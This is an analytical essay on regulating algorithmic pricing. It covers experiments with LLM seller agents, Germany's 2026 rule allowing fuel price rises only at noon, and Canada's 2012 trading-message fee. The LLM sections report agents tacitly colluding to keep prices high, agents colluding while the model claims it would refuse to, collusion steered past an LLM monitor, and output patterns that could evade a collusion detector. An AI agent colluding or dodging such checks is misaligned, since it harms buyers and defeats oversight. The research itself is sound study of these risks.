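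The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit. The first added a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the second added that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Over the last 50 periods, prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt. They were substantially higher with the first, and exceeded the monopoly price in some runs. When the researchers reran the first prompt's test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

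The agents' reasoning about avoiding price wars is part of the explanation. Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. These changes are small compared with the gap between 1.47 and 1.93, so other causes probably matter too.

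The runs also give a rough estimate of how strongly each seller's price responds to the other's. Under the first prompt, a seller's price moved by about 0.10 for each change of 1 in its rival's previous price, and by 0.48 for each change of 1 in its own previous price. If something pushes both sellers' prices down, the total effect is therefore (1 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48 − 0.10), or about 1.25, times the direct effect. Under the second prompt, the factor is only about 1.03. Both factors are based on ordinary price movements within runs, so they may not hold for a large, sudden cut.

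Wording that should have weakened collusion didn't always do so. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make a future price war less of a threat. With that instruction, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without it, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. Asking the model would not have revealed the collusion either, since GPT-4 replied that it would not help a user collude with other sellers.

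### What the sellers can see

More recent work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how a seller sets up its agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. In this market, most conventional learning algorithms end up charging close to cost.

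Two agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, set up much like those of Fish and colleagues, kept prices so high that buyers received only 15 percent of the total gains from trade. The researchers then gave each agent a summary of its own results instead of the full price history, hid the rival's price, and had the agent choose a new range of prices to draw from once every 25 or 50 periods. Competition between these agents drove prices almost to cost, leaving buyers with 95 percent of the gains.

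To find out which change mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with distinct products and altered one feature at a time, running each version five times. Hiding the rival's price cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half, and so did summarizing the history. Having the agent choose a range of prices instead of a single one made little difference.

A marketplace might therefore consider hiding sellers' prices from each other's agents, but this could fail when the agents differ. In one run, an agent with the full history faced one that could not see its rival's price. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with 0.36 in a similar run where both agents could see each other's prices. These were single runs, so the exact prices mean little, but the first shows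 that prices can still be high when one agent cannot see its rival's price.

### A market that two sellers can divide

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a ban directly. Their market uses *Cournot competition*, in which two sellers choose how much to make of two products, A and B, and the total made of each product determines its price. When that total is Q units, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2. Seller 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while seller 2 has the opposite costs. Each can make up to 100 units a round.

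If both sellers compete, each makes about 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products then sell for 63.3, and each seller earns 1,444 a round. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output.

They can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of the product it can make more cheaply and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each seller earns 1,800. Either seller could gain another 200 in a single round by making 20 units of its rival's product. But if the rival did the same and they returned to full competition, each would earn 356 less in every later round than if they had kept the market divided. So each has a reason not to make the other's product, even though they have never agreed to this.

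### No rule, a ban, and a ban with fines

The researchers ran this market under three regimes. In the first, agents were told only to maximize long-run profit. In the second, a notice in the prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing products and restricting production to raise prices. It warned agents that their decisions might be monitored.

The third regime added enforcement. After each round, a program checked the public record of production and market shares for four signs of collusion:

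- both sellers changing their output in the same direction at once
- the two sellers' output staying very similar for several rounds
- one seller dominating a product
- a seller concentrating on one product

The first finding brought a warning. Further findings brought fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension of several rounds. Sellers could regain good standing by behaving well for a few rounds. Each round, both sellers received a notice showing their own status, their rival's status and how to recover.

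Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six model pairings. Three pairings used two copies of the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three were the possible mixed pairs.

To measure collusion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked at how unevenly each seller divided its output between the products and how far one seller dominated each product. After comparing both figures with the competitive outcome, they gave each run a tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), and no run received a 0.

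| Regime | Mild (1) | Moderate (2) | Strong (3) | Severe (4) | Average tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 11.1% | 17.8% | 21.1% | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 11.1% | 20.0% | 24.4% | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforcement | 47.8% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The difference between no rule and a written ban is small enough to be due to chance, but the effect of enforcement is far too large to be explained that way.

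### Why fines can work when words do not

The simplest reason is that a fine takes away the extra profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for this as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its expected size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, dividing the market earns each seller an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35 percent of 1,800 is 630, which removes the gain if a seller expects to pay it in at least 57 percent of rounds. At the 100 percent rate, expecting to pay the fine in one round in five is enough to remove the gain.

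A seller's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. It stays out of the rival's product because it expects the same in return. If the seller expects fines to push the rival into making both products, it expects competition in its main product whatever it does. It would then earn at most 1,089 a round by staying specialized, compared with 1,444 by making both. The rival's expected fine therefore gives the seller a reason to compete even if the seller never pays a fine itself. A written ban is unlikely to have this effect unless the seller believes its rival will obey.

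The experiment can't separate this from the direct effect of a seller's own fines, because both sellers faced the same system. Fining only one seller and telling the other about it could separate the two. The program also issued fines often, with 427 in total, or nearly five per run, along with 303 warnings and 12 suspensions.

The ban may also have failed because of its wording. It told each agent to choose quantities that "maximise YOUR firm's profit", and dividing the market may do that. But other experiments also found that instructions have only a weak effect. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even when their prompts told them not to.

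Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with a financial penalty in the market that Fish and colleagues used, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the significant difference between the two prompts. Garra based these damages on an economic model of cartels in which fixed fines alone do not change the price a cartel eventually settles on. Damages work better in that model because they grow with the overcharge, so a cartel can reduce them by charging less.

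### Who decides what counts as collusion

The judge in *Institutional AI* was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, which has advantages over having someone read the agents' reasoning. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) found that GPT-5's stated reasoning matched its behavior best in a market where it also kept prices above the competitive level, so accurate reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. *Collusion Risks* showed that researchers could steer an agent toward collusion without another language model detecting it from the agent's reasoning.

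The study measured success by almost the same things that the program punished. The notices also told sellers to diversify, so those that did would score better whether or not prices fell. Sending the same notices without fines would show how much the fines added.

The tier also ignores prices, so it can be misleading. The table shows the tier for four possible outcomes in the example market. In each one, the two sellers mirror each other.

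| Output of cheaper / other product | Price | Profit per seller | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7 (competition) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 / 0 (full division) | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 / 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 36 / 24 | 70 | 1,560 | 0 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that sellers in the earlier experiment they replicated often settled at about 80 and 5. This outcome counts as severe collusion, even though buyers pay less and sellers earn slightly less than under competition.

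Something similar may have happened in the new experiment. With no rule, the two sellers together earned an average of 79,829 per run, which equals 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. The study quotes a notice from round 25, so the runs lasted at least that long. The sellers therefore earned at most about 11 percent more than they would have under competition, and less if the runs lasted 28 rounds or longer. Enforcement clearly made sellers specialize less, but it may not have saved buyers any money.

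The last row of the table shows how sellers could avoid detection. If they made 36 and 24 units, they would charge as much as under full division while looking less specialized than competing sellers. The program might still detect that their output stayed similar, but competing sellers' output is also fairly similar, so a threshold strict enough to catch this could produce many false alarms. The study does not show whether any sellers found this strategy. They had only a few dozen rounds to look for it, and nobody retrained the models on their profits after fines. Such training would make a model much more likely to find it.

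False alarms may have been common. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, including at least 34 of the 43 that ended in the mild tier. Some sellers in those mild-tier runs may have started to collude and stopped after a warning, while others may never have colluded. The researchers say they set the thresholds to keep false alarms low, and the system refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough. Running the detector on sellers programmed to compete would directly estimate its error rate.

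Enforcement worked more consistently across models than the penalties in Chen's experiments. The average tier fell in all six pairings, to between 1.53 and 2.07. The written ban had mixed results. The average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini, though each average comes from only 15 runs. Enforcement may have been more consistent because the notices included instructions for recovering, so sellers had less to work out. Still, the six pairings used only three models, and all three now have successors.

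Mixing models did not reduce collusion in this market, although *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites other work in which LLM agents colluded less when they differed. A platform therefore shouldn't count on a mix of models to keep its sellers competitive.

### When only some sellers use agents

In real markets, some sellers still set their own prices. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) model this case in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. N sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, each price can be anything from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets every sale. The agents start with a set of strategies in which no seller could earn more by changing only its own. Such strategies can keep the price at 1 by threatening to punish any seller that charges less.

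One agent's owner then starts setting prices by hand. In the model, the owner follows a *no-regret* strategy, which in the long run earns nearly as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices the others actually charged.

Suppose ten sellers share the market equally at a price of 1, so each earns 0.1 a round. To stop an agent from undercutting, the others must threaten to hold its profit to about 0.1 or less, for example by dropping their own prices to 0.1. The person undercuts anyway, and the agents carry out the threat. More elaborate threats can keep the average price somewhat higher, but only up to roughly (1 + ln N)/N with N sellers, which is about 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred.

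This result holds only if the person replaces an agent that earned no more than the median profit. If the most profitable seller switches instead, the price can stay near 1. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators might therefore do better to audit the less profitable sellers and require them to use no-regret pricing.

The result also assumes that the agents keep their old strategies. If they can recognize the person and adapt, they no longer have to carry out threats designed for one another, and the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. LLM agents may be able to adapt in this way. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, an agent faced a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it when it made none. The agent began matching the program's price in the third period, and by the twenty-first both were charging the maximum.

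Agents find it much harder to keep prices high alongside several people than alongside one. With M no-regret sellers, the long-run average price can be at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the agents do, which is 0.74 for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. The proof assumes that products are identical and buyers always choose the cheapest, so prices would probably fall less in a market with distinct products. Products were distinct in Garra's experiment, yet a third seller that set prices at random pushed the LLM agents' prices below the competitive level for that market.

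A rule-setter might therefore want to keep some independent sellers in the market, but those sellers may also have reasons to switch to LLM agents. Over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, Bichler and colleagues' more competitive LLM agent took 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit, mainly by undercutting them.

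## Germany's rule that fuel prices may rise only at noon

Both people and pricing programs set fuel prices in Germany. The noon rule took effect for all of them on 1 April 2026. It limits only price increases, so stations can still cut prices at any time. None of the studies of the rule mentions LLM agents, so this case is evidence about people and older pricing software.

### Eight price rises a day

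Germany has about 15,000 fuel stations. Since 2013 they have had to report their prices almost in real time to a unit of the federal cartel office, and apps show those prices to drivers. Six companies make 84 percent of sales, according to ZEW.

Prices in this market follow what economists call *Edgeworth cycles*. Stations undercut each other in small steps until prices are so low that one station raises its price sharply and the others follow. Before the new rule, the number of cycles had grown from one a day to seven or eight, and a station changed its prices more than 20 times a day.

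In *Analyse*, a forecast for the price-comparison site benzinpreis.de, Richter (2026) measured this pattern on eleven working days around the start of March. Prices rose in waves at about 5:30, 9:00, 11:30, 14:00, 16:00, 18:00, 20:00 and 22:30, with each wave averaging between 3 and 6 cents a liter. Over a day, the average station raised its price by a total of 31.7 cents and cut it by 29.5. Because prices soon fell back after each rise, the average price stayed within a range of about 9 cents.

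### How much of the pricing is automatic

The main evidence on pricing software in this market comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Such software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but there was no public record of who used it, so the researchers inferred its use from how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly at about the same time.

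Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers estimated its effect using how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which depends more on headquarters than on local conditions. They found that adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted.

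If the software had only cut costs or predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern instead suggests that the software weakened competition, which pricing programs can learn to do without instructions. However, the method can misclassify stations, because a new manager or company policy could also change all three habits at once.

It is uncertain how many price decisions software was making by 2026. If 15,000 stations each change prices more than 20 times a day, that is over 300,000 changes a day, which would be hard to manage by hand. But a head office could make many of these changes by following a simple timetable, and one decision there can cover hundreds of stations.

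The noon rule also makes it harder to tell which stations use pricing software. It changed how often every station adjusts its prices, so a sudden change in that frequency after 1 April is weak evidence that a station adopted software. Researchers could still use stations' earlier behavior to classify them as likely software users or non-users, then check whether the rule affected the two groups differently, but ZEW did not do this.

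### What the rule was for

The Bundesrat (2025), the chamber of parliament that represents Germany's states, had already expressed concern in a resolution that frequent price changes were making the market harder to follow. The Iran war began on 28 February 2026, and oil prices rose sharply. The economy ministry proposed the noon rule on 11 March, three weeks before it took effect.

The Bundestag's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), responds to drivers' complaints that a price they found in an app had often changed by the time they reached the station. It aims to make prices more reliable and help drivers choose when to buy by allowing fewer increases, and to preserve competition by allowing unlimited cuts.

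The drafters also expected lower prices, but from a package of three measures. The other two gave the cartel office stronger powers against excessive wholesale prices and weak competition. The noon rule's main aim was predictability, so higher prices would be a harmful side effect rather than a failure to achieve that aim.

The bill set fines of up to €100,000 for a forbidden increase and left enforcement to the states. It also required the economy ministry to report on the rule after a year.

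### Why a limit on increases can raise prices

A station choosing its noon price doesn't know how busy the rest of the day will be or what its rivals will charge. Starting high is safer because the station can cut its price a few minutes later but can't raise it until the next noon.

The economist Philipp Denter models this for a single seller in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*. The model has two periods. The first begins at noon, when the seller can set any price. In the second, the seller can only keep or lower that price.

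Suppose a station has no costs, and afternoon drivers buy 10 − p units at a price of p. In the evening, demand either stays the same or rises to 20 − p, with equal probability, and the station learns which before setting its evening price. The most profitable price is 5 when demand is 10 − p and 10 when it is 20 − p. Without the rule, the station charges 5 in the afternoon and an average of 7.5 in the evening, so its expected price, averaged over the two periods, is 6.25.

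Under the rule, a station that charges 5 in the afternoon can't raise its price to 10 for a busy evening. Its best afternoon price is now about 6.67, which it keeps if the evening is busy and cuts to 5 if the evening is quiet. The afternoon price is 1.67 higher than before, and the price in a busy evening is 3.33 lower. Since only half of evenings are busy, the two changes cancel out and the expected average price stays at 6.25.

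Now suppose that demand on busy evenings is 30 − p, for which the best price is 15. The best compromise price is 8.33, which earns an expected 116.7 over the two periods. Starting at 15 earns an expected 125, because the station can charge the full price on busy evenings, even though it sells nothing in the afternoon, when nobody will pay more than 10. The expected average price rises from 7.5 to 12.5.

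| Demand on busy evenings | Afternoon price | Expected average price | Buyers' benefit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 − p | 5 → 6.67 | 6.25 → 6.25 | 43.75 → 56.25 | 87.5 → 79.2 |
| 30 − p | 5 → 15 | 7.5 → 12.5 | 75 → 62.5 | 150 → 125 |

Under Denter's formal condition, the average would stay at 7.5 in the second case and the switch would come at 40 − p. But the proof omits a comparison between the profit from the best compromise and the profit from the best price above 10. Including it puts the switch at about 27 − p.

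Buyers gain in the first case, even though the average price doesn't change, because the rule lowers the price when they most want to buy. They lose in the second case. The size of this effect is unrealistic, since no real station would set a price that drove away all its afternoon customers, but the incentive to start high doesn't depend on it.

None of this requires collusion, since the model has only one seller. The whole increase is a direct effect.

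The model can't explain an increase in the profit column, because a rule like this can never raise a lone seller's profit. The seller could have followed the same pattern voluntarily. The price per liter can rise in the model, but if the rule increased the stations' total profits, their responses to each other must have contributed. ZEW notes that more predictable pricing may contribute by making it easier for stations to coordinate without an agreement. Denter expects that competition could either weaken or strengthen the incentive to start with a high price.

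### The effect on petrol and diesel

Researchers at ZEW and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) compared stations' margins in the two weeks before 1 April with those in the two weeks after. They defined a station's margin as the pump price without taxes and fees, minus a three-day average of the wholesale price at Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp. They then tested whether margins jumped on 1 April relative to their earlier trend, adjusting for weekdays, public holidays and school holidays.

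For petrol, the estimate with all these adjustments was 5.7 cents a liter, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 cents. The effect peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled slightly below 6.

For diesel, the estimate was 2.3 cents, with an interval from about −3 to +7. That interval includes an effect as large as the one on petrol, although the result is often reported as no effect. Diesel margins were already swinging widely before the rule, during a worldwide diesel shortage. The researchers also suggest that stations may have avoided raising diesel above €2.50 a liter, where drivers and politicians might have reacted strongly.

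*Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, a working paper from the research institute RWI, instead used a statistical model to estimate what prices would have been without the rule, and compared these estimates with actual prices. Petrol prices were nearly 5 cents higher than estimated, while the rule had no discernible effect on diesel prices.

ZEW's margin excludes value-added tax, so a margin increase of 5 to 6 cents adds about 6 to 7 cents at the pump. The gap between the two petrol results is therefore slightly larger than it looks, but still well within ZEW's uncertainty.

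The bigger problem is that neither study has an untreated group. Every station in Germany came under the rule on the same day, so anything else that changed margins around 1 April could look like an effect of the rule. ZEW had more than 400,000 daily observations of petrol margins, but they covered only four weeks and one rule change, so data from more stations wouldn't solve this problem.

The oil shock is the most obvious alternative explanation. According to the bill, the cartel office found that German pump prices rise very fast when crude oil gets more expensive and fall slowly when it gets cheaper. Margins therefore widen for a while whenever costs fall. The three-day average in ZEW's calculation allows for a short delay, but probably not for a slow decline over weeks. Denter puts the average crude price about 1 cent lower in the two weeks after the rule than in the two weeks before,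 which seems too little to explain most of a 5-cent rise. But wholesale petrol prices can move differently from crude.

The rule probably raised petrol margins in April. They had been fairly steady, then jumped suddenly when the rule took effect. The size of the increase is much less certain, and these estimates don't show whether it lasted. *12-Uhr-Regel*, an article in the trade magazine Autohaus, reported in June that the government's first evaluation had also found that fuel had probably not become cheaper.

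### Does it matter when people buy?

An economy ministry spokesman said ZEW's study could only be suggestive because it had no data on how much fuel drivers bought at each price, according to RTÉ's *German petrol price control law has backfired*. If most drivers had moved their purchases to the cheapest hours, they could be paying less even though the average posted price was higher.

The objection is reasonable, but the hourly figures limit how much it can explain. ZEW describes margins as lower in the morning, but its hourly estimates are relative to midnight. At 7 a.m. the effect on petrol was about 5 cents smaller than at midnight. If the midnight effect was close to the daily average, margins at 7 a.m. were about the same as before the rule, and at other times they were higher. Denter's comparison of raw prices supports this, with a higher average in every hour of the day.

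If so, drivers who kept their old routines didn't save money at any hour. Only those who switched from an expensive time to a cheap one could have gained, and we would need sales data to show how many did. The cheapest time is now late morning, which the head of Germany's consumer federation called inconvenient for most working people.

Sales data would also help explain the reaction of the independent stations. ZEW found that margins rose most at brands with fewer than 50 stations, about 0.8 cents more than at the big chains, and suggests that large companies held back for fear of attention from regulators. Yet dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents to an industry survey wanted to scrap the rule. A higher margin is little help to a station that sells less fuel or has to wait a day to correct a pricing mistake.

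The effect also varied by region and was about 1.2 cents larger in the south than in the west. The study's introduction describes the effect in the east as weaker or absent, but its table shows the effect was 0.7 to 0.9 cents larger there than in the west.

### Fewer changes and larger swings

The rule made price changes less frequent, as its drafters wanted. The average fell from 22 changes a day to eight, according to Justus Haucap, director of DICE and a co-author of the ZEW study, in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026). In its June evaluation, the government put the new average at six or seven.

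But prices varied more within a day under the new rule. The motoring association ADAC found that the price of E10, a common grade of petrol, varied by 14.6 cents over an average day and diesel by 18.4 cents, according to dpa's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* (2026). The previous records were 12.5 cents for E10, in May 2025, and 16.7 cents for diesel, in May 2022.

Suppose a station cuts its price by 1 cent an hour. If it can raise the price every three hours, each increase needs to be only 3 cents, and the price stays within a 3-cent range. If it can raise the price only once a day, it needs a single increase of 24 cents to make up for all the cuts. The old waves kept the range small because each increase came before the price had fallen far.

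In practice the swing grew much less than this example suggests, so stations must have cut their prices less. With one increase a day, the cuts between two noons must add up to roughly the size of that increase. ADAC's figure therefore implies cuts of about 15 cents a day for E10, half of what Richter measured in March. This estimate is approximate because ADAC's range may come from average prices, and individual stations can vary more.

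The rule gave stations a good reason to be more cautious about cutting prices. Before April, a station that matched a rival's cut could undo it within a few hours. Now it must keep the lower price until noon. Each cut therefore costs the station more, and as stations make fewer cuts, rivals have fewer to respond to. This second-order effect would raise prices without anyone coordinating.

Whether drivers gain or lose from the larger swing depends on when they refuel. In June, a driver filling a 50-liter tank with E10 could save an average of €7.30 by buying just before noon instead of just after. Someone on a long trip who runs low at lunchtime pays the highest price of the day. Haucap also reported that some stations had changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn such large margins at night, a response that price data alone would not show.

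### What the forecasts got wrong

At least two forecasts appeared before the rule took effect. Richter's, dated 12 March, used the measured pattern of waves to work through five scenarios. For the first two to four weeks, Richter expected prices to jump by 31 to 34 cents at noon and to be somewhat higher on average, because no station would know how its rivals would react. In the scenario Richter considered most likely after the first month, stations would raise prices by 31.5 cents at noon, then lower them slightly faster than before as they competed for evening customers. The average price, weighted by estimated sales at each hour, would be 2.7 cents lower.

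Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, asked a narrower question: if the government allows one increase a day, which hour keeps prices lowest? The model has two stations and two kinds of drivers. Some compare prices, while others buy at the nearest station regardless. With no limit on increases, each station charges

p = c + τ/λ,

where c is the cost of a liter, τ reflects how costly it is for drivers to go to the other station, and λ is the share of drivers who compare prices. When λ is low, stations can charge more.

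Siemroth estimated λ for each hour from actual prices in February. The average price was 188 cents at 7 a.m., when many people are commuting, and 178 cents at 7 p.m. With the evening λ set to 1, the morning estimate was 0.74.

In this model, if stations can raise prices only at 11 a.m., a price cut to attract careful shoppers in the evening would still apply to commuters the next morning. Stations therefore charge the same price all day, about 180.7 cents, and the average driver saves 0.2 cents. Siemroth doesn't report a figure for noon, but applying the same procedure to the published hourly data gives a saving of just under 0.2 cents and a price that varies by less than 2 cents over the day.

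| | Swing within a day | Average petrol price |
|---|---|---|
| Siemroth's model, applied to noon | Under 2 cents | 0.2 cents lower |
| Richter, first weeks | About 30–32 cents | About 1–2 cents higher |
| Richter, after one to three months | 29 cents | 2.7 cents lower |
| Observed | 14.6 cents (June) | About 5–7 cents higher (April) |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing, but the differences are large enough that the rows can still be compared. Richter correctly predicted that the swing would grow and that prices would rise at first, although they rose more than expected. Siemroth's model predicted the wrong direction for both.

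Richter's main mistake is a good example of the Lucas critique. The forecast assumed that stations would keep cutting prices at about the speed measured in March, or a little faster. But stations had chosen that speed under a rule that let them reverse any cut within hours, and the best speed changed when the rule did.

Siemroth's model lets stations adapt to the new rule, but it assumes that they know demand and costs in advance and can work out what their rival will do. Stations in the model therefore have no reason to set a high price at noon as a precaution, and they don't repeatedly undercut each other before the next noon. The model also assumes that drivers don't change when they buy, which Siemroth acknowledges as a limitation.

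The model still illustrates how a small direct effect could grow. In the model, a station's best response is to raise its price by half a cent for each cent its rival adds. This makes β 0.5 in the formula for cascades, so the total effect is twice the direct effect. If uncertainty led each station to add 3 cents at noon, apart from any response to its rival, prices would end up 6 cents higher. Nobody has measured β for German stations since the rule began, so this shows only that modest caution could be enough to produce a rise like the one ZEW found.

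### Apparent breaches at a fifth of stations

The consumer service Mehr-Tanken found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations, or 19.7 percent, had raised prices at forbidden times, according to dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). The count covered 1 April to 11 May and left out increases between 11:30 and 12:30, since these could be noon increases reported early or late. The share ranged from 8.2 percent in Berlin to 25.6 percent in Bavaria.

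Compliance was better than these figures suggest. Stations raised prices outside noon about 17,000 times over 41 days, which affected at most 2.7 percent of station-days, counting each day a station was open as one. At their earlier rate of seven or eight increases a day, the same stations would have raised prices more than four million times in 41 days. Breaches were too rare to explain much of the change in average prices.

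Some of the recorded breaches may not have been real. The head of the independent stations' association said that a price change has to pass through the checkout system, payment terminals, price boards and pumps before it reaches the cartel office, and that slow connections or a customer still filling up could delay it. Such delays could explain an increase recorded at 12:40 more easily than one at 6 p.m. The cartel office reported some serious deviations in the first weeks, along with technical errors and increases a few minutes late.

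Unlike Moltbook's first comment limit, this rule clearly changed behavior almost everywhere, perhaps partly because breaches are easy to detect. Stations already had to report each price change within five minutes, and the drafters planned to forward suspicious cases to state authorities automatically.

### What Austria's experience could predict

Germany copied the rule from Austria, which has allowed increases only at noon since 2011. The German bill cites the Austrian model several times, so the Austrian results were the best available evidence on what would happen in Germany.

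The results of Austria's rule were mixed, and researchers disagree on how to read them. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) compared Austrian prices with a *synthetic control*, a weighted combination of other places chosen to match Austria's prices before the rule. Siemroth and Denter both describe the result as a fall in prices, which Denter says was clearest for petrol. ZEW cites the same study as part of inconclusive evidence that shows no clear effect on average prices.

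Siemroth also cites Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017), who found lower prices in Austria, and Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), who suggest that greater price transparency may have partly undone the initial fall. But Obradovits (2014) showed in theory how such a rule could weaken competition and harm consumers, and Haucap and Müller (2012) found that the Austrian rule tended to raise both prices and profits in laboratory markets.

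Germany also left out an important part of the Austrian system. ZEW points out that Austria's public price comparison shows only the cheaper half of stations. A station that starts too high at noon therefore risks being left off the list drivers use, which gives it a reason to start lower and works against the incentive in Denter's model. In Germany every station's price is public, so a station that starts high doesn't run this risk.

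This difference could explain why the rule may have lowered prices in Austria and raised them in Germany, but so could others. Germany introduced its rule during an oil crisis, in a market where prices had been cycling seven or eight times a day. Introducing Austria's display rule in some German regions before others could help separate these explanations. Researchers would need to watch stations near the boundaries, where those with and without the display rule would compete for the same drivers.

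### The push to abolish it

By September 2026 the rule had few defenders outside the federal government. Schleswig-Holstein submitted a motion to abolish it to the Bundesrat, which was due to consider the motion on 25 September. The state's transport minister said that the rule had brought no noticeable relief and that stations seemed to use the noon jump to build a buffer for the rest of the day. ADAC also wanted the rule abolished entirely. In June it had argued that oil companies were adding a risk premium at noon, an explanation close to Denter's, but it had no direct evidence of the companies' reasons.

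The rule was still in force when the motion reached the Bundesrat. The Bundesrat could not repeal it alone, because repealing a federal law also requires a vote in the Bundestag, the main chamber. Under the bill, the federal government could instead suspend the rule by regulation if the Bundestag agreed.

On the same day, the Bundesrat approved a tax cut of about 17 cents a liter on petrol and diesel from 1 October, according to Express' *Gesetz passiert Parlament* (2026). An earlier cut of similar size had applied for two months from 1 May. Both cuts will complicate the economy ministry's report on the rule, due after April 2027, because stations may not pass on all of a tax cut at once, and the part they keep would look like a higher margin.

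Repealing the rule would provide a second natural experiment. If the rule added 5 or 6 cents to petrol margins, margins should fall by a similar amount once stations can raise prices at any time again, provided that no tax change or jump in oil prices comes in the same weeks. If margins did not fall, either the oil shock had caused more of the April rise than ZEW estimated, or stations had learned to keep margins high under the noon rule and no longer needed the rule to do so.

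## Canada's 2012 fee on trading messages

Korajczyk and Murphy found in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) that fast trading programs in Canada sent an average of 117,000 orders and 113,000 cancellations a day for each heavily traded stock in early 2012. On 1 April that year, the market regulator IIROC began charging for these messages. The programs were conventional trading algorithms, so this case is not direct evidence about LLM agents.

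### How a program makes a market

Most trading on a stock exchange combines two kinds of order. A *limit order* offers to buy or sell at a stated price and stays open until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A *market order* accepts the best offer available. A *market maker* posts limit orders both to buy and to sell, and earns the *spread*, the gap between its buying and selling prices.

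Suppose a share is worth $10.00, and a program offers to buy at $9.99 and sell at $10.01. It earns 1 cent a share on an ordinary trade. Then news raises the value to $10.05, and a faster trader buys at $10.01 before the program can cancel. The program loses 4 cents a share, which wipes out the profit from four ordinary trades. In general, a market maker breaks even when

s = qJ,

where s is half the spread, J is how far the value jumps, and q is the fraction of its trades that happen at an outdated price. With J at 5 cents and q at 20 percent, s is 1 cent. If the program updates its orders less often and q rises to 25 percent, s must rise to 1.25 cents.

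This is why most of a market maker's messages never lead to a trade. It cancels and replaces its orders whenever something, such as a trade on another exchange, suggests that the price is about to move. *"Modern" Market Makers* (Malinova and Park, 2017) reports that after almost half of all trades, a fast trader canceled an order on a different exchange within 5 milliseconds. When an investor buys on several exchanges at once, some offers can therefore disappear before the investor's orders reach them.

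### A price that depended on everyone else

IIROC monitored trading on all of Canada's stock exchanges and recovered the cost from its members. It had previously split the cost among them by the volume of shares each traded. Under the new rule, it split its technology costs by each member's number of messages and its other surveillance costs by each member's number of trades. Every order, change, cancellation and trade counted as a message.

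Three days before the change, IIROC (2012) said that it wanted fees to reflect what drove its costs, and that about 85 percent of firms would pay less. It also told critics that it had tried to stay neutral between traders who post offers and those who accept them. Getco, a large electronic market maker, had warned that firms like it would update their orders less often, take more risk and widen their spreads.

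*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013), the main study of what happened, estimates that IIROC's technology costs were about 850,000 Canadian dollars a month and that traders sent around 3.3 billion messages a month in late 2011. This works out to 0.026 Canadian cents per message. If every firm had cut its messages by 30 percent, the price per message would have risen to 0.037 cents and the total bill would have stayed the same. But a small firm that cut its own messages would still have saved money, so each firm had a reason to cut.

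### A market maker's cost per trade

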